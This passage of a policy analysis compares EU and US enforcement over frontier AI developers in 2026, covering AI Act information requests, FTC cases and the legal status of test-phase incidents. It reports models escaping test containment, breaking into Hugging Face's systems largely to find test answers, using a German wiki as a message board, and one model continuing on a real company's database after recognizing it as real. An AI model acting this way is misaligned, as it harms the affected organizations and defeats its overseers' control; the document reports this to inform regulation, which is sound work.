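The NSA can test a model that it can buy or download, but it needs the developer's help to test one before release. Breaking Defense (2026) was therefore only partly right to argue that developers cannot opt out of NSA oversight because the order directs the agency to run the benchmark regardless.

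The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). When Trump signed the order in June, the White House said, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (Fortune (2026)). The two positions are compatible if the NSA only wants to study the models, but outsiders can't easily tell whether that's true while the framework remains unpublished.

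The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies, chairs the administration's AI task force. The task force agreed on the deadlines for the White House accord. Its authority comes from the president, so it can coordinate federal agencies but can't create new legal duties for companies. It would need an agency that already has the legal power to force a company to act.

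### US laws that could compel a developer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they tested and monitored chatbots that act as companions.

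The FTC can sometimes make a company delete a model. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled FTC charges that it had misled users about facial recognition, and had to delete the models it had built with their photos. But the FTC has no general power to review models before release, and it usually can't impose a fine for a first deceptive statement. To act against a dangerous model, it would also have to show deception or unfair harm to consumers, which may be hard if the danger is a future attack on a power grid.

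The Defense Production Act comes closest to supporting a compulsory reporting system. It lets the president collect information about industries that matter for national defense, and Biden relied on it for his reporting rule. It also lets the government require companies to prioritize defense contracts. Officials might try to use that power to obtain a model for testing, but a developer could argue that a safety inspection is not a purchase of goods or services for defense. Neither power clearly allows the government to block a commercial release. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it.

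Export controls have had a stronger effect. The restrictions that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June presumably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals in the United States. It does not require the department to set safety standards or publish test results.

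Criminal law applies mainly after a crime has been committed. Section 4 of the White House order relies on existing laws against identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud. Prosecutors could obtain a developer's records with a subpoena or a warrant, but only when investigating a suspected crime, and a dangerous model is not a crime in itself.

### Staff and expertise

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk cites a New York Times figure of about 40 for the office's AI safety unit in late September. The two numbers probably describe the same team. The whole AI Office had more than 125 people in 2025, but many work on other matters, such as research funding.

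Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the team from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item. AI Founders expects that, until then, the office will mostly respond to complaints instead of checking companies systematically. That seems plausible for smaller developers. But so few companies make the most powerful models that 36 people can follow them fairly closely, though fully evaluating several models at once would be difficult.

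The AI Office can get help from outside experts. Besides the Scientific Panel, it has used contractors, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety. Hungary has proposed the more ambitious step of placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. Martino Lena considers access necessary but not sufficient, because test results alone don't show why a developer decided it had tested enough.

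CAISI also started small. Congress provided up to $10 million for its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, in the 2024 budget. That doesn't pay for many specialists when AI companies are competing to hire them, although CAISI can borrow testers from other agencies.

The rest of the US government's capacity is harder to compare. The NSA's budget and staff numbers are secret, and probably only a small part of the agency works on AI models. CISA lost roughly a third of its employees in 2025. The FTC had about 1,200 employees that year, but they handle consumer protection and competition across most of the economy. Executive Order 14409 called for hiring more cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment program, but these recruits would not necessarily test models.

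The AI Office is therefore limited mainly by a shortage of staff, which the Commission can try to fix by hiring. CAISI's main constraint is its lack of legal power, and it would need Congress to give it the right to inspect a model without the developer's consent.

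## What has been enforced so far?

By 6 December 2026, the European Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 developers of general-purpose AI models. It had not announced a formal proceeding, a compulsory evaluation, an order or a fine against any of them. The US federal government tests models by agreement with developers, so it has no testing requirement to enforce. Its enforcement under general law has mostly been Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cases against smaller companies that made false claims about AI products.

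### The EU's first requests for information

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers over model developers begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
| 1 September | The Commission confirms the requests in public |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesman says it can withdraw or recall models |
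| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 14 October | Euronews reports formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 25 November | The Commission confirms those requests and describes the questions |

The 24 August date comes from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. The Commission said nothing publicly until its midday press briefing on 1 September, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). That explains why some accounts date the first requests to September.

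The Commission has not published a list of recipients or an exact number. The figure of more than 30 comes from press coverage, including *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* in the trade publication Global Relay. Reuters repeated the figure in an October interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). She confirmed that Chinese companies had also received requests.

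One line of inquiry covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and transparency. Reuters described the copyright questions as a later step, while the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, presented the two as parallel. Mätzler, whose account is closer to Regnier's, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties, which suggests that the other recipients were asked only about their general duties. Few companies make models that powerful, so the questions to many of the 30 were probably only about documentation and copyright policies.

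It is less clear how the AI Office chose which developers to ask. Virkkunen said early on that the requests did not cover every developer because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October she told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The two statements are hard to reconcile for OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most advanced models but were already talking to the office. In September, the Commission would not say whether either company was among the 30 (*More than 30 AI companies were covered*).

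The most likely explanation for the August round is that the office wanted to fill gaps in its knowledge. If so, a request did not imply suspicion, and a company left out may have answered the same questions earlier. An AI Office official had complained in March that larger developers were hesitant to share information, even through the compulsory summary of training data, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). After 2 August, the office no longer had to rely on voluntary cooperation.

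The Reuters story also put the maximum fine at 7 percent of worldwide turnover, which is the AI Act's limit for banned uses of AI. The limit for developers of general-purpose models is 3 percent.

### Virkkunen's October speeches

Virkkunen gave the fullest official account of the safety questions on 9 October, in her opening remarks to the Scientific Panel. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the questions covered three topics, starting with security, which included whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen listed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". She named no companies there, but said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and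 Anthropic*, 2026).

The questions about external evaluation could be the most useful of the three. The Code of Practice leaves much of the choice about outside testing to developers. By asking every leading developer the same questions, the AI Office can compare their answers and see which developers do the least outside testing.

Virkkunen told Reuters on 9 October that she was assessing the responses, so at least some developers had replied within about six weeks. The Commission has not said how good the answers were or whether anyone missed a deadline.

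### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent the requests to these two companies after their models broke into other organizations' systems. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew. At the end of July, an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally" (Euronext). The companies then voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin.

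The Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November, in European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office had asked the two companies about:

- every case in which a model had breached containment
- whether any of these cases had affected the EU
- what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices

Both companies had chosen which incidents to disclose. The first question covers every case, so it tests whether they had left any out. They could now be fined for an incomplete answer, but not for leaving incidents out of the documents they volunteered in the summer.

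The Commission has not said when it sent these requests. According to its November notice, the Scientific Panel had contributed questions since its special meeting on 9 October. Euronews reported the requests five days after that meeting, so either the panel worked very quickly or the office sent further questions later. Panel members can't demand anything from a developer themselves. At the special meeting, they had also discussed how well people can monitor what models are doing and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves (European Commission).

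Euronews called all this an investigation, which is fair in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Commission did not mention formal proceedings in its notice and can request information without opening them.

### Incident reports and the threat of a recall

OpenAI also filed an incident report about a different case, in which its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission confirmed the report to Reuters on 7 September, two days after OpenAI publicly acknowledged the case. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the arrival date matters because developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the case for weeks. Regnier added that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about what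 the company planned to do.

At the Commission's daily briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked Regnier about OpenAI's agents. He answered that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

This accurately described the Commission's powers but did not announce a plan to use them. There is no public sign that the Commission had by then started the formal evaluation it would need before requiring safeguards. Still, according to Cornelißen, it had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. For a company that sells subscriptions across Europe, even a small chance of losing the market matters more than a fine it could pay from a few days' revenue.

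A day earlier, it had emerged that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These tests seem to be the closest the EU has come to an official evaluation so far. However, no public document describes them as an exercise of the Commission's formal power to evaluate models. They are probably more like the cooperative testing that CAISI does in the US.

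### Channels for complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office has also set up a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on someone else's model, according to Mätzler. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

The last of the three channels helps enforce a duty that would otherwise be hard to police. If a developer refuses to tell a hospital software company where its model tends to fail, the company can now report this to an authority that can demand the missing documents. The company may hesitate to do so if its product depends on a good relationship with the developer.

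Whistleblowers could matter more for safety, because the AI Office can ask a developer for all its test results but cannot easily tell if any are missing unless someone inside the company says so. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during investigations. The Commission does not appear to have published how many complaints or tips have arrived.

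### No formal proceeding, evaluation, order or fine

The Commission had announced none of these against a developer of a general-purpose model by 6 December. Three EU bodies that advise on the AI Act met in November, and the Commission published an account of each meeting. On 16 November, the AI Office gave the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, "insights on its enforcement activities" (European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). On 18 November, the AI Board, which represents the member states, discussed AI incidents (European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026)). On 23 November, the AI Office briefed the Scientific Panel on its "first enforcement actions", and the only ones the Commission described were the requests for information.

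The office may have gone further in private. The August requests went unreported for a week, and the Commission might not announce an evaluation while it is under way. A fine or a withdrawal would be much harder to keep secret, because customers and investors would notice.

Critics already think enforcement is too slow. In early October, Uuk reported that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, had said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. By late November, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

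### What a four-month record can show

The best comparison is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission also enforces itself against the largest companies. Its rules began to apply to the first group of very large platforms in late August 2023. The Commission sent X, formerly Twitter, a request for information that October and opened formal proceedings on 18 December. It fined X €120 million nearly two years later, on 5 December 2025.

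| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act rules for model developers |
|---|---|---|
| First request for information | Within 2 months | Within 1 month |
| First formal proceeding | Just under 4 months | None after 4 months |
| First fine | About 27 months | None after 4 months |

At the same pace, the first fine under the AI Act's rules for models would come in November 2028. The steps required before a fine also take time. The absence of a fine after four months therefore shows almost nothing about whether the Commission is willing to impose one.

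The lack of a formal proceeding is slightly more informative, but it also has innocent explanations. Most of the evidence about an AI model is inside the company that built it, whereas anyone could see what was happening on X. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the platform team also had more staff and could draw on years of experience with competition cases.

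The same article, written before the powers applied, expected developers to watch whether the AI Office would use information requests routinely or save them for exceptional cases. The office wrote to more than 30 companies in its first month, so four months in, a request is an ordinary part of selling a model in Europe. Lawfare argues that similar early steps in platform regulation persuaded companies that had treated compliance as a formality to take it more seriously.

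It is fairer to criticize the Commission for how slowly it acted on the two companies at the center of the summer's incidents. It knew about the incidents by the end of July and had its new powers from 2 August, but the first report of a formal request about them came ten weeks later. In the meantime, it had sought the companies' voluntary cooperation but had not obtained what it needed.

The record also doesn't show whether developers comply with the law. Their answers are confidential, so outsiders can't tell a thorough reply from an evasive one. If the Commission imposes no fines for years, the companies may have fixed their problems in private, or the Commission may never have found them.

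### Voluntary testing leaves the US nothing to enforce

| Date | Federal step in the United States |
|---|---|
| 9 September 2024 | Commerce Department proposes a reporting rule for developers |
| 25 September 2024 | FTC announces five AI cases, including DoNotPay and Rytr |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order behind the reporting rule |
| 28 April 2025 | FTC announces a settlement with Workado |
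| 11 September 2025 | FTC orders seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots |
| 22 December 2025 | FTC cancels its order against Rytr |
| June 2026 | Commerce Department puts export controls on two Anthropic models |

A developer that refuses to let CAISI or the NSA test its next model breaks no federal law, so officials cannot penalize it for refusing. The first deadlines under the White House accord fall on 31 December, so no company could have missed one yet.

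Comparing the number of enforcement actions under the two systems is misleading because voluntary testing in the US has no requirements to enforce, so its count can only be zero. A count of zero in the EU means that the Commission has not yet punished anyone.

### The reporting rule that the US never finished

The federal government came close to having a reporting rule to enforce in 2024. That September, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order a standing rule, with public comments due by 11 October.

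A company's quarterly notices would have covered any model above the order's computing threshold that it was training or planned to train within six months. The bureau would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. These were similar in form to the requests that the AI Office sent two years later, but the bureau would have sent them automatically, whereas the AI Office sends requests only when its officials decide to.

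The penalties would have been very different. Willful refusal to answer such a survey under the Defense Production Act carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is too small to matter to a large AI company, but the risk of prison would presumably concern its executives.

The bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order, and it has not issued one since. There is also no public record of the government penalizing a company under the earlier reporting duty. The United States therefore has no history of enforcing mandatory reporting on advanced models.

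### FTC cases over false claims

The FTC has been more active. On 25 September 2024 it announced five cases as "Operation AI Comply". Three involved schemes that promised easy income from online shops supposedly run with AI. Another was against DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

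These cases have continued under the Trump administration. Workado claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was right only 53 percent of the time on ordinary writing, because its developer had trained the underlying model mainly on academic texts. Under the settlement announced in April 2025, Workado may not make such claims without reliable evidence.

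Deception law worked well in the Workado case because the company advertised a specific accuracy figure, a customer might have relied on it, and a test proved it wrong. But Workado could have lawfully sold the same tool if it had advertised 53 percent accuracy or given no figure. The law gives developers a reason to be accurate about the tests they choose to publicize, but it doesn't encourage them to run or publish any others.

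### The reversal of the Rytr order

In the fifth case in Operation AI Comply, the FTC relied on a broader theory. It accused Rytr, which sold a writing assistant, of giving other people the means to deceive, not of lying to its own customers. Users could enter a few words and get a customer review full of invented details about a product, and some subscribers had produced thousands of them. Rytr accepted an order not to sell any service dedicated to writing reviews.

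Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman the following January. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review past orders and seek to cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025. It concluded that the original complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order burdened innovation without helping consumers.

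The original case was open to reasonable objections, since people can also use such a feature to polish honest reviews. But the case mattered beyond fake reviews because its legal theory could have applied to developers of much more powerful models. The FTC might have made the same argument against a company that sold a model knowing that customers mainly used it to write convincing scam messages. After the reversal, the FTC seems unlikely to use that argument against a model developer soon. A future commission could take a different view, because the agency changed its position on the law without a court deciding the question.

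### Inquiries into model developers

The FTC's study of companion chatbots is the closest the federal government has come to a compulsory inquiry into pre-release testing. On 11 September 2025 the agency ordered Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and Character.AI's parent company to explain, among other things, how they tested for harm to children and teenagers before and after release, how they enforced age limits and how they made money from user engagement.

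Studies of this kind can take years. The FTC took about a year to report on investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and nearly four years to report on the data practices of social media companies. It does not appear to have published findings on companion chatbots yet.

The agency has also investigated OpenAI. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that the agency had sent the company a long demand for records about false statements ChatGPT made about people and about a leak of user data. No public charges followed.

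The FTC does not appear to have brought a case in 2026 against a developer of an advanced model over how it tested the model or what it disclosed about the risks. The most forceful federal action of the year was the Commerce Department's use of export controls against two Anthropic models in June. The department did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a safety rule, because there was none, but it took both models off the market within days. The European Commission has not yet done this to any model, although it has a law written for the purpose.

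## Do the rules reach models that have not been released?

The answer is unsettled in the European Union. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but the Commission argues that it can act when a model escapes from a test and affects outsiders. No court has ruled on this. In the United States, no general federal law requires a developer to report such an escape, though computer crime and consumer protection laws can apply whether or not the model is on sale.

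### The incidents of 2026

Three developers have reported that their models broke into other organizations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests with weaker safeguards than their customers get, an approach the EU's Code of Practice calls for.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several of the company's models got around controls meant to keep them offline. In July they entered Hugging Face's systems, largely to look for test answers. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part and copied some private data into a public dataset. An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that a model was getting unauthorized internet access, but the company did not discover the intrusion until a security alert on 19 July.

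OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had accessed three organizations' systems, starting in April. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and continued after identifying the company as real in its written reasoning. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion about its own target. Anthropic has since reported a fourth incident.

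Google's Gemini accessed the systems of three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular. According to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), the fictional company it was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. Google said that no damage resulted and that the model stopped once it determined that the systems were real. The company also said it did not consider this a case of misalignment (Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026)).

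The Anthropic and Google cases complicate the argument for more external testing. Outside evaluators can assess a model more independently, but someone also has to secure their computers.

### The case that the AI Act does not apply

The argument for an exemption has four steps:

1. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market.
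2. The models had not gone on the market when they escaped.
3. An escape is an accident during testing and does not place a model on the market.
4. The Act's safety duties therefore did not cover the incidents.

Bot Mutiny reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never envisaged agents escaping from tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service.

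He seems right about the escape itself. Hugging Face did not receive a product from OpenAI. It suffered a break-in.

The claim that the models were not yet on the market is harder to defend. It is true of OpenAI's internal research model, but OpenAI had scheduled the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol for 9 July, the day before the models began using stolen or exposed Hugging Face credentials. If the release happened on time and included Europe, Sol was already on the EU market when it took part, and the exemption covers only activity before a model is on the market. Anthropic has also released Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, two of the three models in its report, but the report does not show whether each was tested before or after its release.

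### The Commission's broader reading

A Commission official told Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, and the incident affected EU customers. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

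The comparison is a good reason to have such a rule, but the Act does not clearly contain one. Article 2(8) depends on whether a developer has placed a model on the market, not on whether the model has affected that market. The Commission has better arguments than this comparison.

One argument is that the Act's safety duties begin before release. The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that they apply from the start of a model's main training run "until its retirement". Article 55 partly supports this, since it requires developers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. But the duties fall on a "provider", defined as one that places a model on the market, so the argument is strongest for a model that eventually goes on sale. Now that GPT-6 Astra is available in Europe, for example, the Commission can reasonably ask how OpenAI controlled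 the risks while developing it.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines this as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. That describes a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on real patients. The Anthropic and Google tests took place on machines connected to the real internet, but they were simulations that someone had connected by mistake, so the definition fits them poorly. It fits the OpenAI case, in which the models broke out, even less well.

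If OpenAI built its internal research model from the same main training run as a model it was already selling, the Commission could also argue that the two are legally one model, as it does when a developer trains its own model further. OpenAI has said only that the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not show whether the two share a training run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model, which gained unauthorized access to OpenAI's own systems in a separate test, belonged to the same family as Astra. That helps the Commission less, because Astra did not reach the EU market until September.

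The Commission could also focus on the company instead of the escaped model. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab made a similar suggestion to Soares, which was to check whether the companies had followed the Code of Practice, whose safety framework covers the whole company.

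This last approach, together with Sol's involvement, gives the Commission its best case. The Commission could argue that a company selling powerful models in Europe had not managed the risks of developing them, without having to prove that an escape places a model on the market.

Other experts are less certain than Scannell or the Commission. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing, because the Act is product legislation. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission has the powers it needs. But he described the power to restrict or recall models as covering those "placed on the EU market", and he wants clearer rules to discourage irresponsible behavior.

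### What the Commission and the Court of Justice would have to decide

The Commission decides whether to open formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc). The Commission can also establish facts that outsiders can't, such as which models came from the same training run.

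Only the Court of Justice can settle the legal questions, including whether the exemption ends when a model escapes and whether a company that sells one model has safety duties for another that it keeps to itself. A ruling would most likely come from a challenge to a Commission decision, which could take years.

The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described all happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The safety duties already applied, but a company would probably argue that the Commission can't fine it for conduct that predates this power. The Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued after that date, such as poor safeguards or incomplete answers to its questions.

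Even if the Commission wins these arguments, a recall would do little about a model that was never on sale. OpenAI has already locked away the weights of its internal research model. Pandit pointed out that a developer can say it has shut down one model and is using another. He thinks regulators should specify what safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until the developer fixes a safety problem.

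### Models that stay inside the company

Developers also use unreleased models for their own work, such as writing code and running experiments. A company could keep its most capable model to itself for months, or never release it.

Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Recitals guide how courts read a law but are not binding by themselves.

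If a developer used an unreleased model only to design experiments for its researchers, the duties probably would not apply. If the same model wrote and maintained the software behind the company's public chatbot, the Commission could argue that the model was essential to a product. If it screened job applicants in Dublin, it would affect people's rights.

A model that broke into a database of personal information would affect people's rights too. But the recital is about how a company uses a model, and a developer could reply that it never used the model for that purpose. The rules are therefore least certain for unreleased models, which outsiders know less about than any others.

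The voluntary White House accord is clearer than the EU's binding law about unreleased models, because it explicitly calls for monitoring of training as well as deployment.

### What applies in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, does not distinguish between released and unreleased models. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization. According to Defense One (2026), human hackers would face prosecution for the kinds of attack that AI agents have carried out in research tests. But an AI model can't be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to show that a person, or a company acting through its staff, intended the access.

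That would be difficult on the facts made public so far. Anthropic had told its models that they were offline. According to OpenAI, the people handling the problem did not fully understand the warning signs, which looks more like carelessness than intent. The case would be very different if managers had watched an agent attack a real company and let it continue.

The California lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach may test sooner how far a company is responsible for acts its staff did not direct.

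The federal government's voluntary early-access arrangements do not cover models that a company intends to keep for itself. Executive Order 14409 provides for 30 days of access before a planned release to trusted partners, and these models have no planned release.

Federal law also imposes no general duty to report incidents like these. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, found no US legislation that required OpenAI to disclose the incidents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not have covered them. The AI task force's October demand for incident reports had no statutory basis.

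The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel answers after the fact. It sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, as Curi first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Sends Civil Investigative Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The agency also plans to make senior executives testify.

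The FTC doesn't need to show that a developer has placed a model on the market, so its reach may be wider than the Commission's in this respect. But it would have to connect a break-in during a test to consumer harm or deception, and neither is obvious when the direct victim is another technology company.

### What each government learned, and from whom

| Incident | European Commission | US federal government |
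|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems, July | OpenAI told it before announcing its role publicly | No public date |
| Anthropic models access three organizations, from April | Anthropic told it before the public knew | No public date |
| Google model accesses three companies, May | No known report | No known report |
| OpenAI agents take over a German-language wiki, spring | OpenAI filed a report, on an undisclosed date | OpenAI declined to tell two members of Congress about similar cases |
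| OpenAI models reach RubyGems, a software library, May | OpenAI filed no report | No public date |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its summary of its incidents that it told a US agency about them. They may have done so privately, especially since both have testing agreements with CAISI.

The wiki case shows the difference most clearly. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar incidents. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer (Nolan). The wiki takeover had already happened, and OpenAI later reported it to the Commission. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state legislature, asked whether this proved the need for mandatory requirements. The contrast is reasonable evidence that a legal duty gets companies to disclose information, although OpenAI may also have wanted to stay on good terms with an authority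 that could fine it.

Soares notes that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report required under EU rules on the RubyGems incident. This suggests that the Commission thinks the reporting duty can cover models in testing, despite the exemption.

OpenAI argues that developers lack a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised in September to publish a framework (Euronews (2026)). This argument is reasonable for cases like the wiki, which don't clearly trigger any of the Code of Practice's deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm. The argument is much weaker for Hugging Face, where the models broke into a company's systems and took credentials.

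Both governments also relied on others to find out what had happened. Independent researchers documented the wiki takeover, and Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in researchers from two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research. Nolan reports, however, that OpenAI limited their review to roughly one week of events and gave them only a few days on site. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the developer for future access and have to consider how hard to press it.

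Google's case took the longest to become public. Irregular says it notified the affected developers in late July, but Google did not publicly confirm the incidents until 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them (Sabin).

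## Could federal requirements in the US become compulsory?

Federal requirements could become compulsory, but probably not soon. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several laws that would require developers of the most powerful models to do safety testing and reporting. None had passed, and President Trump had opposed new regulation. The existing compulsory safety rules come from the states, and federal officials have repeatedly tried to displace them (known legally as preemption).

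### The main proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Rep. Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
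| Status | Revised in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft, released on 2 December |
| Who checks the models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Is approval needed before release? | No | Yes | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce secretary can block a release |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

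Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have a separate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. In August, Warner and Schiff were among the senators who told the administration that a rigorous process for evaluating models "requires a statutory framework" (Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)).

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Trahan wrote the first version of the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and they introduced it with four cosponsors on 23 July. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the November revision, though Trahan has said that they are still talking. The July version sorted developers into three tiers, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

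| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
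| Very large frontier developer | Has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion over the same period | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously |

The computing threshold is ten times the one for systemic risk in the EU's AI Act. A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would be subject to extra safety duties in Europe but not under this bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow the regulator to raise the threshold but not lower it. That is a weakness because training keeps getting more efficient.

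In other ways the July version is close to the AI Act and its Code of Practice. It would require developers to write safety frameworks, set risk thresholds, protect their model weights and report incidents. But developers would have to publish more about safety than the EU requires. The framework, the reports on individual models and the yearly audit report would be public, with redactions, while the EU's Model Report goes to the AI Office in confidence. The bill's summary lists no duty to publish a summary of training data or adopt a copyright policy, both of which the AI Act requires.

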